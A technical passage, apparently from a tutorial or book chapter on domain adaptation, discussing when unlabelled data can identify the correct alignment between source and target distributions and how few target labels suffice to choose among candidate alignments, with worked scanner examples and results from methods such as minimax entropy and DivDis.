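Linear maps are a strong restriction, but we saw earlier that flexible maps tie on nearly any data. *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations* (Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues, 2026) allows nonlinear maps but requires them to preserve distances. The task is to match each item's representation in one neural network with its representation in another, without knowing any pairs, when both networks have learned to represent the same kind of data. The paper defines the distance between two representations as the distance between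 the corresponding data points, measured along the surface on which the data lie. Both networks then have the same distances, whatever their internal coordinates.

Under this requirement, the ties correspond to symmetries that preserve both the distances and the distribution. Small changes to the distribution can remove these symmetries. If data is spread evenly over a sphere, every rotation is a symmetry. A slight concentration of data around one point leaves only the rotations about that point's axis and the reflections through planes that contain it. A second, smaller concentration off the axis leaves one reflection, and a third, smaller still and off the plane of that reflection, leaves none. Syrota and colleagues prove that symmetric distributions are the exception, in the sense that an arbitrarily small change can always remove all the symmetries and, once they are gone, a sufficiently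 small change can't bring one back.

That helps little in the two-cluster case. The reflection preserves all distances, so only an imbalance between the clusters can rule it out. A 50.1/49.9 split counts as asymmetric, but exploiting it takes 680,000 readings.

Syrota and colleagues had the same difficulty with photographs of faces, because flipping every photograph left to right barely changes the distribution. They aligned pairs of networks 35 times, using a separate set of 7,500 faces for each network, and succeeded 28 times. In the seven failures, the alignment paired faces with their own mirror images. It ranked the mirror image first for 87% to 99% of test faces and the correct face first for at most 11%. A developer who assumes that distances between readings are preserved would also exclude the true alignment if a real scanner stretches one part of its scale and compresses another.

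### Small or gradual change

Another option is to choose the alignment that changes the data least. Optimal transport explicitly looks for the way of turning one distribution into the other that moves the points least, usually measured by the average squared distance.

Let the source have two small, equally common clusters centred at $m$ and $-m$ in the plane, and let the second scanner turn every point by an angle $\theta$ about the midpoint. Moving each target cluster back to its own class costs about

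$$2\lVert m\rVert^2(1-\cos\theta)$$

per point, and moving it to the other class costs about $2\lVert m\rVert^2(1+\cos\theta)$. At 60° the correct pairing costs $\lVert m\rVert^2$ and the swapped one three times as much. At 120° the costs are the other way round, so optimal transport swaps the classes. The changeover comes at 90°.

If the scanner also adds a constant offset $c$, both costs rise by $\lVert c\rVert^2$, so the choice between them stays the same. With balanced classes and squared distances, an offset of any size is therefore harmless, and the choice depends on how far the clusters have moved relative to one another. This fits a remark by Gulrajani and Hashimoto that an earlier guarantee for optimal transport covers only symmetric positive-definite linear maps. Such maps stretch and squeeze the data but never turn a vector by 90° or more.

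With many classes, the corresponding condition is that pairing each source class with its own target class gives a total distance no larger than any other pairing. *Mapping conditional distributions for domain adaptation under generalized target shift* (2021) calls this condition cyclical monotonicity. It holds, for example, if each class has moved only a little. The paper's method also estimates the target's class proportions, so it can handle the cats and dogs that exact matching mixes up. The proof further assumes that the chosen map moves each source class as a whole onto a single target class, and that no target class can match a mixture of the others. Under these assumptions, the solution is unique, matches the classes correctly and gives the right proportions. A developer can't check the distance condition without labels, because it involves the true target classes.

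Gradual self-training can handle larger changes if data from the intermediate stages exist. The developer uses the source classifier to label the first, slightly changed batch, trains a new classifier on those labels, applies it to the next batch, and so on. If the clusters turn by 15° per batch, each classifier labels the next batch correctly, and after twelve batches the developer has followed them through 180°. The inputs in the last batch then have exactly the same distribution as the source inputs, but the classes are exchanged. Comparing only those two sets of inputs could not reveal the exchange, so the intermediate inputs add information.

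Intermediate batches help only if the change from one to the next is small. If two clusters on opposite sides of the centre turn by 120° between batches, their new positions are the same as after a turn of 60° the other way, and self-training follows that smaller turn. After three batches the clusters have made a full turn, so the original classifier would again be right about every point, but the adapted one has every label reversed. Sometimes there are no intermediate batches at all, as when a hospital replaces its scanner overnight.

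### A model of how the data arise

A developer can restrict which parts of the data-generating process can change, instead of how much they change. *Partial Identifiability for Domain Adaptation* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2022) assumes that $n$ hidden variables produce each input through an invertible function that is the same in all domains. Most of these variables keep the same distribution, but a small number, $n_s$, change between domains, each through its own monotonic function. The class depends on the unchanged variables and on the values the others had before the domain altered them. The class proportions are the same in all domains.

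Monotonicity contributes much to breaking the tie, but it must mean increasing if it is to exclude the reflection. Only one increasing function can turn one continuous distribution into another. It sends each percentile to the same percentile, which excludes the rank-reversing map that tied in an earlier example. Keeping $n_s$ small also matters. Kong and colleagues warn that, in a set of domains that show the ten digits at different angles, an unrestricted change could match the 1s of one domain with the 9s of another.

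The developer first has to separate the hidden variables that change between domains from the rest, since only their mixture is visible. Kong and colleagues prove that unlabelled inputs are enough for this if, among other conditions, the hidden variables are independent within each domain and there are at least $2n_s + 1$ domains that differ in sufficiently varied ways. Here $n_s$ is the number of changing variables, whereas earlier results often needed $2n + 1$ domains, where $n$ is the total number of hidden variables. With 20 hidden variables of which 2 change, the requirement falls from 41 domains to 5. But even one changing variable requires three domains, and the standard problem has only two, a source and a target. *Causal Generative Domain Adaptation Networks* (2018) also notes that recovering the target's joint distribution from a single source domain requires additional assumptions.

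The percentile rule fails when the second device reverses the scale or when the class proportions change. For example, if the top 30% of source readings and the top 70% of target readings come from diseased patients, the rule labels only the top 30% of the target as diseased and misclassifies 40% of all target patients.

Other work tries to loosen these conditions. Li, Cai and colleagues, in *Subspace Identification for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, describe the need for enough domains, monotonic changes and fixed class proportions as stringent. *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* divides the hidden variables into the causes of the label, its effects, and the other causes of those effects. Adapting to the target then requires identifying how the label depends on its causes, and how the effects depend on the label and their other causes. To make this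 possible from unlabelled inputs, the paper assumes that each relation can vary between domains in only a few ways. The domains may then differ in more respects, but the developer still has to trust that the target varies only in the permitted ways.

Side information can also break the tie. A method by Shrestha and Fu (2024), as described by Shrestha and colleagues, matches several conditional distributions at once instead of only the overall one. Suppose both hospitals record whether each patient is an inpatient or an outpatient, the two groups are equally large, and 70% of inpatients but only 30% of outpatients are diseased. Half of all patients are then diseased, so the shift and the reflection tie. Among inpatients, however, the reflection puts 70% of the readings where the source has 30%, so it fails. A wrong alignment can still tie with the right one only if it preserves every group's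 distribution, which becomes less likely as the groups become more varied.

If the record has nothing to do with the disease, both groups are balanced and the tie remains. If the second hospital treats its sickest patients as outpatients, so that the two shares are swapped, the reflection matches both groups perfectly and the developer will choose it. The side information can also be the target labels themselves. In an experiment that turned upright digits into rotated ones, Shrestha and Fu's method used the digit shown in each image, in both domains, which gives away the target labels if the task is to recognise digits.

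Shrestha and colleagues' own method replaces this information with one correct pair and a sparsity condition. For every source feature, some group of target features must have that feature as their only common influence. The sparsest matching map can then differ from the right one only by rearranging features and transforming each separately, such as by reversing its ranks. A reversal leaves a single value unchanged, so a randomly chosen pair rules it out with probability 1. In the scanner example, the shift and the reflection agree only at a target reading of 10, so scanning one patient on both machines would identify the right map unless the target reading was 10.

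On simulated two-dimensional data, one pair reduced the average translation error from 0.83 to 0.17. On the rotated digits, the error with one pair was 0.20, against 0.60 for CycleGAN. Turning outlines into rotated photographs of shoes took ten pairs, which the researchers attribute to inexact sparsity and imperfect optimisation. The sparsity condition can also fail completely. Each raw measurement in an MRI scan depends on the whole image, so the correct map from images to raw measurements is not sparse, and searching for the sparsest map would be a mistake.

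### Whether the label causes the features

Causal direction affects how much we can learn about the labels from unlabelled inputs. The label may cause the input, as when a disease affects the appearance of a scan, or the input may cause the label, as when the dose of a drug affects recovery.

When the features cause the label, $P(x)$ and $P(y \mid x)$ come from separate mechanisms. If a second hospital gives higher doses, its records of doses show exactly that, and they contain nothing about whether its patients respond differently. The developer may still use them to weight the source examples, as under covariate shift, but not to find out whether $P(y \mid x)$ has changed. When the label causes the features, the separate mechanisms are $P(y)$ and $P(x \mid y)$, and the inputs combine the two:

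$$P(x) = \sum_y P(y)\,P(x \mid y).$$

A change in either mechanism usually changes $P(x)$, and both mechanisms help determine $P(y \mid x)$. For this reason, *When few labeled target data suffice* (Ha and Chen, 2025) restricts its causal models to this second case.

The source data may not show which case applies. As Ha and Chen point out, a standard linear regression with normally distributed data fits a single domain equally well in either direction. Suppose $y = x + \text{noise}$, where $x$ and the noise both have mean 0 and variance 1. Then $y$ has variance 2, and $x = y/2 + \text{noise}$, where this noise has mean 0 and variance 1/2, describes exactly the same joint distribution.

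Now let the target inputs have variance 2 instead of 1. The best linear prediction multiplies $x$ by the covariance of $x$ and $y$ divided by the variance of $x$, and the result depends on what we think has happened:

| What changed, with everything else as before | Best prediction of $y$ in the target |
|---|---|
| $x$ causes $y$, and $x$ varies more | $x$ |
| $y$ causes $x$, and the noise in $x$ grew | $0.5x$ |
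| $y$ causes $x$, and $y$ varies more | $1.5x$ |
| $y$ causes $x$, and the effect of $y$ on $x$ changed | $0.87x$ or $-0.87x$ |

All five predictions are compatible with the same source data and target inputs. Knowing that the label causes the features rules out only the first. The developer also has to know which part of the process changed, and in the last row even that does not determine the sign.

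### What unlabelled data can refute

Unlabelled data can sometimes show that an assumption is false. If the developer expects 70% of patients to be diseased at both hospitals but finds that the target clusters split 60/40, neither the shift nor the reflection matches, so at least one assumption must be wrong. But if the diseased share at the second hospital has fallen to 30%, the reflection matches exactly, and the developer sees no sign that an assumption has failed.

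An assumption breaks a tie by excluding a world that would have produced exactly the same source data and target inputs, so no test of those data can show whether the exclusion was justified. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as the scanner's manual, a disease registry or a patient whose diagnosis is known. In the balanced scanner example, one diagnosed patient can replace the assumption, and we would then choose the wrong alignment only 2.3% of the time.

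## How many labels choose among a finite set of alignments

The 2.3% figure comes from treating the choice between the shift $t-10$ and the reflection $10-t$ as a test between two hypotheses. Only labelled target patients can provide evidence about which is correct, and each one provides a lot.

### Shift or reflection

Apply the source classifier after each map. The two resulting classifiers give opposite answers for every patient, so each diagnosis supports exactly one of them. It supports the wrong one with probability $p = \Phi(-2) = 0.023$. The simplest test is a majority vote among the diagnoses. With three labels the vote fails if at least two support the wrong alignment, and with five if at least three do:

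$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 = 0.0015, \qquad 10p^3(1-p)^2 + 5p^4(1-p) + p^5 = 0.00011.$$

But the vote gives a diseased patient with a reading of 10.1 as much weight as one with a reading of 14, although the second is much stronger evidence. To use the position as well, write $u = t - 10$, and let $y$ be $1$ for a diseased patient and $-1$ for a healthy one. If the shift is correct, $u$ follows $N(2y,1)$. If the reflection is correct, $-u$ does, so $u$ follows $N(-2y,1)$. The logarithm of the ratio of the two densities is

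$$\frac{(u+2y)^2 - (u-2y)^2}{2} = 4yu.$$

The developer adds up $yu$ over the labelled patients and chooses the shift if the total is positive. When the shift is correct, each $yu$ follows $N(2,1)$, so the sum over $n$ patients follows $N(2n, n)$ and is negative with probability $\Phi(-2\sqrt{n})$.

| Labels | Error of the majority vote | Error using positions too |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
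| 2 | 2.3% | 0.23% |
| 3 | 0.15% | 0.027% |
| 5 | 0.011% | 0.0004% |

(A second label doesn't help the vote, because when the two disagree the developer has to toss a coin.)

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on tests between two hypotheses, no other test of these labelled readings has a lower worst-case error. The test also combines easily with prior beliefs. A developer who thinks the shift is nine times as likely as the reflection adds $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ to the total. A single label contributes 8 on average, so it usually outweighs a mistaken belief of that strength about the scanner.

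Heavily overlapping clusters need more labels, but still not many. When the centres are one standard deviation apart, the correct alignment predicts about 69% of labels correctly. Keeping the risk of choosing the wrong alignment below 5% takes 17 labels using the vote, or 11 using the positions.

### The accuracy gap

The same reasoning works for any two candidates, even if they aren't opposites. Suppose one is more accurate than the other on the target, by a gap $g$. For each labelled example, let $D$ be $1$ if only the better candidate is right, $-1$ if only the worse one is, and $0$ otherwise. The expected value of $D$ is $g$.

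The developer picks the candidate with more correct answers, so the choice can go wrong only if the sum of the $D$s is zero or less. For any $s > 0$, the quantity $e^{-s\sum D}$ is then at least 1, so the probability of a wrong choice is at most the average of that quantity, $(\mathbb{E}\,e^{-sD})^n$. Choosing the best $s$ gives

$$P(\text{wrong choice}) \le (1-g^2)^{n/2} \le e^{-ng^2/2}.$$

The error therefore falls exponentially with the number of labels, at a rate that depends on the gap. For the shift and the reflection, $g = 0.95$, so each extra label multiplies the first bound by 0.30. With five labels, this bound is 0.24%, about twenty times the vote's actual error.

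To bring $e^{-ng^2/2}$ down to 5%, the developer needs 24 labels for a gap of 50 points and 600 for a gap of 10 points. A small gap makes the choice hard, but a wrong choice then loses little accuracy. The expected loss of accuracy is at most $g\,e^{-ng^2/2}$, which is no more than $0.61/\sqrt{n}$ for any gap, or about 10 points with 40 labels.

The digit experiments show both situations. On 2 versus 7 in five shared dimensions, Vega and Greiner found an anti-alignment without target labels, while using labels to choose among the restarts gave an alignment 6 points better than the unadapted classifier. They write that the labels also let the algorithm recognise when no adaptation is needed, so the unadapted classifier was presumably one of the options. If so, the 5-point loss on the same pair in thirteen dimensions was probably due to sampling error. When two candidates have accuracies of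 85% and 80% and make their mistakes independently, choosing between them with 40 labels picks the worse one about 28% of the time.

### Labels when the clusters are already known

In *On the exponential value of labeled samples*, Castelli and Cover (1995) proved a similar result for ordinary classification, with one distribution and two classes. They assume that the learner knows the two component distributions and their proportions from unlimited unlabelled inputs, but not which component is which class. As *Improvability Through Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) explains, the learner then only has to decide between two alternatives with a likelihood ratio test, the kind of test that gave $4yu$ above. The extra error over the best possible classifier shrinks exponentially with the number of labels.

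Their second paper, *The relative value of labeled and unlabeled samples in pattern recognition* (Castelli and Cover, 1996), compares two problems. In the first, the learner knows what each class looks like but not how common it is. Labelled and unlabelled examples then both help, and their relative value is the ratio of their Fisher informations, which measure how precisely an observation determines a parameter. For the scanner with balanced classes, this ratio is

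$$\mathbb{E}\big[\tanh^2(2u)\big] \approx 0.93,$$

so 100 unlabelled readings tell the developer as much about the share of diseased patients as 93 labelled ones. The reading nearly always shows which cluster a patient belongs to, and the label adds little.

In the second problem, the learner also doesn't know which of the two distributions belongs to which class. Castelli and Cover show that labels are then necessary, and exponentially more valuable than unlabelled examples. The extra error has two parts. The part from misjudging the class proportions shrinks roughly like $1/m$ with $m$ unlabelled examples, and the part from the risk of swapping the classes shrinks like $e^{-cn}$ with $n$ labels, for some constant $c$. One more label therefore divides the second part by a constant, while dividing the first part by the same constant takes roughly that many times as many unlabelled examples.

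The unlabelled sample therefore has to grow very fast. *Semi-Supervised Learning* (2020) states the condition for the exponential rate as $e^n/m \to 0$, where $e^{10}$ is about 22,000 and $e^{20}$ about 485 million. This condition concerns growth rates and does not set a minimum $m$ for any particular $n$, but it means that the exponential gain from labels eventually stops if the unlabelled sample stays the same size.

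In the scanner example, the source data are nearly dispensable. The developer could find the clusters at 8 and 12 from the target readings alone, then use one diagnosis to tell which class each one is. The source data become valuable when the target inputs don't show where the boundary between the classes is. For example, if $z$ has independent, skewed coordinates and forms no visible clusters, only the source labels show where that boundary is.

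### More than two candidates

Suppose the developer has $K$ candidates, and call a candidate bad if its accuracy is at least $g$ below the best. There are at most $K-1$ bad ones, and each beats or ties with the best one with probability at most $e^{-ng^2/2}$. The chance that any of them does is at most the sum, so the risk of choosing a bad candidate stays below $\delta$ if

$$n \ge \frac{2}{g^2}\ln\frac{K-1}{\delta}.$$

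The number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of $K$. Fewer are needed if the correct candidate never makes a mistake, because the developer can discard any candidate at its first error. A candidate that is wrong on a share $g$ of the target makes no error on $n$ labels with probability $(1-g)^n \le e^{-gn}$, so the factor $2/g^2$ in the number of labels falls to $1/g$.

| Candidates | Gap of 50 points | Gap of 10 points | Gap of 10 points, best candidate perfect |
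|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 | 600 | 30 |
| 10 | 42 | 1,039 | 52 |
| 1,000 | 80 | 1,981 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 135 | 3,363 | 169 |

(All entries are for a 5% risk and come from the bounds, so fewer labels may be enough.)

*A Discriminative Model for Semi-Supervised Learning* (Balcan and Blum, 2009) proves a general version of this result for learning from a single distribution. We specify in advance how a good classifier should relate to the inputs, for instance that its boundary shouldn't cut through a cluster. Unlabelled data then eliminate the classifiers that violate this requirement, and the number of labels needed grows with the logarithm of the number of classifiers that remain. In our problem, the requirement is that an alignment match the marginals.

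When infinitely many candidates remain, Balcan and Blum replace them with a cover, a finite set of representatives such that every remaining candidate disagrees with one of them on at most a small share $\epsilon$ of inputs. For the round normal distribution, where every rotation fits the unlabelled data equally well, 20 boundary directions spaced 18° apart are enough for $\epsilon = 5\%$ in two dimensions, since the correct direction is at most 9° from one of them. In $p$ dimensions the size of the cover grows exponentially with $p$, so its logarithm grows roughly in proportion to $p$. The number of labels needed to learn a linear classifier from scratch grows at the same rate, so adaptation loses most of its advantage.

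One of their examples gives a good reason to use labels only for choosing among finished candidates. It has two equally large groups of points, one positive and one negative. All the points within each group are linked, but there are few links between the groups, and a good classifier should separate few linked points. With only a handful of labels, a classifier can fit them all by calling the labelled positive points positive and everything else negative. This separates relatively few linked points but is wrong on nearly half of all points. The learner avoids this by first reducing the possibilities to four representatives: all positive, all negative, the correct division and its opposite. Six random labels include both classes 97% of the time, and then only the correct division fits them.

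Vega and Greiner considered adding the classification error on the labelled examples to the matching objective, so that the labels would influence the search itself. They didn't test this, because it would have required setting extra weights.

One label can be enough even for a fairly rich family of classifiers. Balcan and Blum prove this for co-training, where each example has two descriptions, such as the words on a web page and the words in links to it. If the descriptions are independent given the class, an efficient algorithm can learn linear classifiers to any desired accuracy from unlabelled examples and one labelled example.

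### Ten classes and 3,628,800 assignments

With ten clusters and ten classes, there are $10! = 3{,}628{,}800$ ways to match them. Assume for now that every cluster contains exactly one class and that the labels are correct. One label from each of nine clusters then settles the matching, since the tenth cluster gets the remaining class. The first label has ten possible values, the second nine, and so on down to two for the ninth, and the product of these numbers is $10!$. Labels from only eight clusters wouldn't be enough, because the classes of the last two could still be swapped.

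If the developer labels random points instead, some labels fall in clusters that already have one. With equally common classes, the next label reaches a new cluster with probability $(10-j)/10$ when $j$ clusters already have a label, which takes $10/(10-j)$ labels on average. Adding up until nine clusters have one gives

$$10\left(\frac{1}{10} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{2}\right) = 19.3.$$

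The developer needs 31 labels for a 95% chance of success. The general rule for $K$ candidates gives 91, since an assignment that swaps only two classes is still right 80% of the time. That number is much higher because the rule treats the 3,628,800 assignments as unrelated, when in fact a single label eliminates nine-tenths of them.

Rare classes require more labels. If two clusters each hold 1% of the target data, the developer needs 50 random labels on average to get one from either cluster, and until then can't tell which cluster matches which class.

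Dan, Leqi and colleagues (2018), in *Sample Complexity of Nonparametric Semi-Supervised Learning*, extend Castelli and Cover's setting to many classes, overlapping clusters and clusters that the learner has estimated imperfectly. They compare two methods:

- Majority vote gives each cluster the most common class among the labelled points in its region.
- Maximum likelihood scores every pairing of a class with a cluster by how well the cluster's density fits the labelled points of that class, then finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total. A standard matching algorithm does this in roughly $K^3$ steps, without listing all the assignments.

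For both methods, the number of random labels they need grows like $K\log K$ when the classes are equally common, as in the calculation above. But the constants in the guarantees are large. Let $\Delta$ be the smallest lead, over all regions, of the correct class over its nearest rival. The guarantee for the vote requires

$$n \ge K\ln\frac{K}{\delta}\left(1 + \frac{18}{\Delta^2}\right),$$

which for ten perfectly separated classes and a 5% risk is about 1,000 labels, when 31 are enough.

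Dan and colleagues found that the vote needs about four times as many labels as maximum likelihood when two normal clusters overlap strongly. The pooled vote in the scanner example would need only $\pi/2$ (about 1.6) times as many as maximum likelihood. Their vote needs more because it counts each region separately, so each count has only half the labels, and both counts must give the right answer.

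Another experiment tested the methods on MNIST with 10% of the labels deliberately wrong. Maximum likelihood recovered the matching almost perfectly with fewer than 40 labels. However, the ten densities were built by fitting one to each digit, which requires knowing which digit each image shows. The experiment therefore tests how many labels it takes to name ten good clusters, but not the harder problem of finding those clusters in unlabelled images.

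### Choosing which points to label

Choosing which points to label also helps when there are two classes. If the developer asks for the diagnosis of a patient whose reading is exactly 12, the total is $8$ or $-8$, and the risk of choosing the wrong alignment is $1/(1+e^8) = 0.03\%$. That one label is almost as useful as three random ones. Labelling a patient with a reading of 10 would not help, because the two maps agree there.

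The same formula gives 0.0006% for a reading of 13, which would be better still, but this assumes the clusters are normally distributed even far from their centres. An extreme reading may come from a damaged slide or an unusual patient, so a typical member of a cluster is the safer choice.

With many candidates, the best point to label is one where half of them predict one class and half predict the other. If such a point always exists and the labels are correct, each label halves the list, and ten labels reduce 1,000 candidates to one. The developer can look for these points before collecting any labels, because finding where candidates disagree requires only inputs. But some sets of candidates have no such points. If each rival differs from the correct candidate only in a small region that no other rival shares, each label rules out at most one rival, and 1,000 candidates can take 999 labels.

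### When a few labels are not enough

All these counts are for sets that contain a correct candidate. Suppose the restarts in the earlier two-dimensional example produced only rotations that are wrong by 90° and 135°, with accuracies of 50% and 16%. A developer using the labels will reliably select the first, which is no better than guessing. Since the number of labels needed grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates, the developer can use many restarts and should also include the unadapted classifier as a candidate. Checking whether the selected candidate performs well takes more labels than selecting it.

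The clusters must also coincide with the classes. Balcan and Blum object that Castelli and Cover's assumption allows only one natural way to divide the data, whereas a collection of documents could plausibly be divided in several ways. The two clusters of target readings might reflect two ways of preparing the tissue, with 60% of patients diseased in one cluster and 40% in the other. Choosing the better assignment with a 5% risk of error would then take about 65 labels, and the resulting classifier would be right for only 60% of patients. Dan and colleagues' error bound includes a term for this mismatch, and that term doesn't shrink with more examples.

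If 10% of diagnoses are wrong at random, the vote's error with five labels rises from 0.011% to 1.4%. The test that also uses positions does worse, at 2.2%, because a wrong diagnosis of a patient with an extreme reading can outweigh several correct ones. If the test allowed for the 10% error rate, no single label could change the odds by more than a factor of 9. Random errors only increase the number of labels needed. But if the second hospital systematically records healthy patients as 1 and diseased patients as 0, the choice is reversed, and more labels make the developer more certain of the reflection, which is the wrong alignment.

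The labelled patients also have to represent the target. Suppose diagnoses are confirmed only for cases that doctors initially got wrong, and that these are the diseased patients with readings below 10 and the healthy patients with readings above 10. They make up 2.3% of patients, and all of them support the reflection. Selecting patients by their readings alone is safe because it leaves the probability of disease at each reading unchanged. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Informative Missing Labels in Weibull Mixture Models* (2026) studies this kind of selection. For its two-class mixtures, labels determine which component is which if both classes have some chance of appearing among the labelled points.

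A label helps choose between two alignments only if they classify that slide differently. Two alignments may agree on all common tissue types and swap healthy and diseased only for a rare type that makes up 2% of slides. The developer then needs to label 149 randomly chosen slides for a 95% chance of including at least one of that type. The two alignments differ in overall accuracy by at most 2 points, but the wrong one gets nearly every diagnosis backwards for patients with the rare tissue. Running both classifiers on the unlabelled slides would show where they disagree, and correctly labelling one of those slides would usually settle the choice.

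## Few target labels in deep networks

The developer needs two classifiers to find the slides on which they disagree, but training a deep network usually produces only one. Each of Vega and Greiner's restarts gives an explicit rotation, which can be compared with the others. The millions of weights in a trained deep network don't show which other alignments would have matched the inputs equally well. More training runs give more candidates, but they are slow. One run on brain scans took 6 to 15 hours in *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging* (Xiong, Gallée and colleagues, 2026).

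### One misplaced pair among many classes

The encoder, the part of the network that maps inputs into the common space, is flexible enough to misplace two classes and place the rest correctly. Suppose there are 126 equally common classes, and the encoder puts target swans on source geese and target geese on source swans. The marginals match as well as they would without the swap. Overall accuracy falls by at most 1.6 points, which is easy to miss among the network's ordinary errors. As with the rare tissue type in the previous section, most randomly chosen labels would be for images that the swap doesn't affect.

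One label from each class may not be enough to identify the correct encoder either. Suppose that with the correct encoder, a classifier labels 60% of swans and geese correctly, mistakes 5% for the other bird, and assigns the rest to other classes. With the wrong encoder, it labels 5% correctly and mistakes 60% for the other bird. A developer who compares the encoders on one labelled swan and one labelled goose picks the wrong one 13% of the time. With three of each, the risk is 2%.

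The developer can put the labels into the training loss, use them to choose among trained models, or fine-tune a trained model on them. The choice matters because a flexible network can fit a handful of labelled images without changing how it classifies other images of the same classes.

### Minimax entropy: labels in the training loss

An early method for semi-supervised adaptation of deep networks came from Saito, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Semi-supervised Domain Adaptation via Minimax Entropy*. The encoder $F$ turns an image into a feature vector, which the method scales to length 1. The classifier $C$ holds one weight vector $w_k$ per class, called a prototype, and predicts class $k$ with a probability proportional to

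$$\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\,\frac{w_k^\top F(x)}{\lVert F(x)\rVert}\right), \qquad \tau = 0.05.$$

An image therefore gets the class whose prototype its features most resemble. The method also uses the average entropy of the predictions on unlabelled target images,

$$H = -\,\mathbb{E}\sum_k p_k(x)\log p_k(x),$$

which is low when the predictions are confident and high when they are spread over many classes. Training combines these steps:

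1. Train $F$ and $C$ to classify the labelled images from both domains. Half the labelled images in each batch come from the target, so the few target labels carry as much weight as all the source labels. The prototypes still end up close to the source features.
2. Adjust the prototypes to increase $H$. They become more similar to the target features in general, which moves them away from the source.
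3. Adjust the encoder to decrease $H$. The target features then gather around individual prototypes.

With $L$ as the classification loss from the first step, the encoder minimises $L + \lambda H$ while the classifier minimises $L - \lambda H$. (Here $\lambda$ is a weight, set to 0.1, and not the joint error.)

The entropy doesn't show which prototype a group of target images belongs to. If the encoder swaps the target swans and geese, the predictions are as confident as before, so neither $H$ nor the loss on the source images changes. Only the loss on the labelled target images rises. The encoder can reduce that loss by moving the whole class or only the labelled swan, much as a classifier in Balcan and Blum's example could fit its few labels by treating them as exceptions. Similar images tend to move together in a neural network, which makes moving the whole class more likely but doesn't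 guarantee it.

Saito and colleagues tested the method on 126 classes from DomainNet, a collection of photographs, clip art, paintings and sketches. They averaged the results over seven pairs of domains and used networks already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They also gave the target labels to the unsupervised adversarial methods DANN and CDAN.

| Target labels per class | AlexNet, 0 | AlexNet, 1 | AlexNet, 3 | ResNet-34, 1 | ResNet-34, 3 |
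|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation, only the available labels | 37.2% | 40.0% | 43.4% | 56.9% | 60.0% |
| DANN | 37.6% | 40.4% | 42.4% | 58.4% | 60.7% |
| CDAN | 35.9% | 39.1% | 41.0% | 62.5% | 66.5% |
| Entropy minimisation | 28.5% | 29.1% | 39.8% | 62.6% | 67.6% |
| Minimax entropy | 40.2% | 44.2% | 48.2% | 66.4% | 68.9% |

(The zero-label column belongs with AlexNet, judging by its accuracies.)

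Minimax entropy had the highest average in every column. DANN barely improved on training with the labelled images alone, and on a third network, VGG, it was 5 points worse with one label per class. Plain entropy minimisation, which leaves out the second step, did badly on AlexNet. Its predictions quickly became confident, but many were wrong, as would happen if target images had gathered around the wrong prototypes. It began to help only at about five labels per class, or 630 in all.

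The labels don't seem to have repaired a large swap of classes. A random shuffle of 126 classes would leave an accuracy of about 1%, whereas minimax entropy reached 40% without target labels. The first label per class added 4 points. Even if that whole gain came from correcting completely misplaced classes, there would be only about 11 of them. The true number is probably smaller, because the unadapted network also gained nearly 3 points from the same labels.

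These label counts understate how many labels a developer would need. Saito and colleagues used three more labelled target images per class for tuning and to decide when to stop training, so the one-label results used 504 labels, not 126. They also drew their examples from data that was already labelled. Someone starting without labels would have to label about 680 random images, on average, to get one from each of 126 equally common classes. The main results come from a single training run per setting, so differences of about one percentage point mean little.

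### Diversify and disambiguate: labels for choosing a head

If training produces only one candidate, the developer can change the training to produce several. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, do this for source data that fit more than one rule. In their main example, the source photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand. A network can classify these perfectly by the animal or by the background, and the two rules disagree only on photographs such as one of a cow in the desert.

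Their method, DivDis, puts several classifiers, called heads, on top of one shared encoder. Every head learns to classify the source correctly. On unlabelled target images, training also makes the heads' predictions statistically independent by minimising the mutual information between each pair,

$$\sum_{a,b} P(\hat y_i = a,\, \hat y_j = b)\,\log\frac{P(\hat y_i = a,\, \hat y_j = b)}{P(\hat y_i = a)\,P(\hat y_j = b)},$$

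where $\hat y_i$ is the prediction of head $i$. An optional third term keeps each head's class proportions close to an assumed value, so that no head gives every target image the same class. The developer then labels the target images on which the heads disagree most and keeps the head with the most correct answers. The default is two heads and 16 labels.

Lee and colleagues chose independence over mere disagreement because a head that always gives the opposite of another's answers relies on the same features. For two balanced classes, the mutual information between two heads is $\ln 2$ when they always agree or always disagree, and 0 when they are independent. The method therefore penalises pairing the shift with the reflection as heavily as pairing two copies of the shift. A developer worried about a complete swap can add the reverse of each head to the candidates. By the rule in the previous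 section, going from two candidates to four raises the number of random labels needed for a gap of 50 points from 24 to 33.

One test used pictures of birds pasted onto backgrounds. In the source, every waterbird was on water and every landbird on land, while the target had all four combinations. Accuracy on the worst of the four was 7.0% with ordinary training and 82.4% with DivDis. A pair of networks trained separately in the ordinary way got 34.8%, and using target labels to choose between them raised this only to 36.0%, presumably because both had learned to rely on the background.

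Adding heads doesn't always solve this. In another test, each input combined four small pictures, any one of which predicted the class in the source. With four heads, the best head for the hardest picture was 53.4% accurate, barely above guessing, although a network trained for that picture reached 68.7%.

On tissue images from a new hospital, DivDis was 90.4% accurate, compared with 68.4% for DANN and 86.7% for NoisyStudent, which trains on its own predictions for unlabelled images. DivDis used target labels to choose its head, so the comparison isn't only between training methods. DANN's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.2 points. Different runs may have settled on different alignments, but unstable training would also produce this kind of variation.

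The gains were smaller on a set of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a drain, which a network can learn to recognise instead of the disease. For patients without a drain, the AUROC rose only from 0.717 to 0.737. The source data in this case included patients with and without drains, so it already gave ordinary training some evidence against relying on the drain.

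*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) makes heads differ in another way, by encouraging confident disagreement on only some of the unlabelled inputs. This seems closer to the case of a single misplaced class, where a good and a bad network agree on nearly all inputs.

### Choosing, fine-tuning or retraining

Lee and colleagues also compared the three uses of labels on the birds and on photographs of faces, giving each method between 4 and 128 labelled target images. One baseline added these images to the training set. The other, Deep Feature Reweighting, trained on the source and then refitted the last layer on the labelled target images. Refitting the last layer used labels much more efficiently than adding them to the training set, but DivDis with 4 labels outperformed both baselines with 128.

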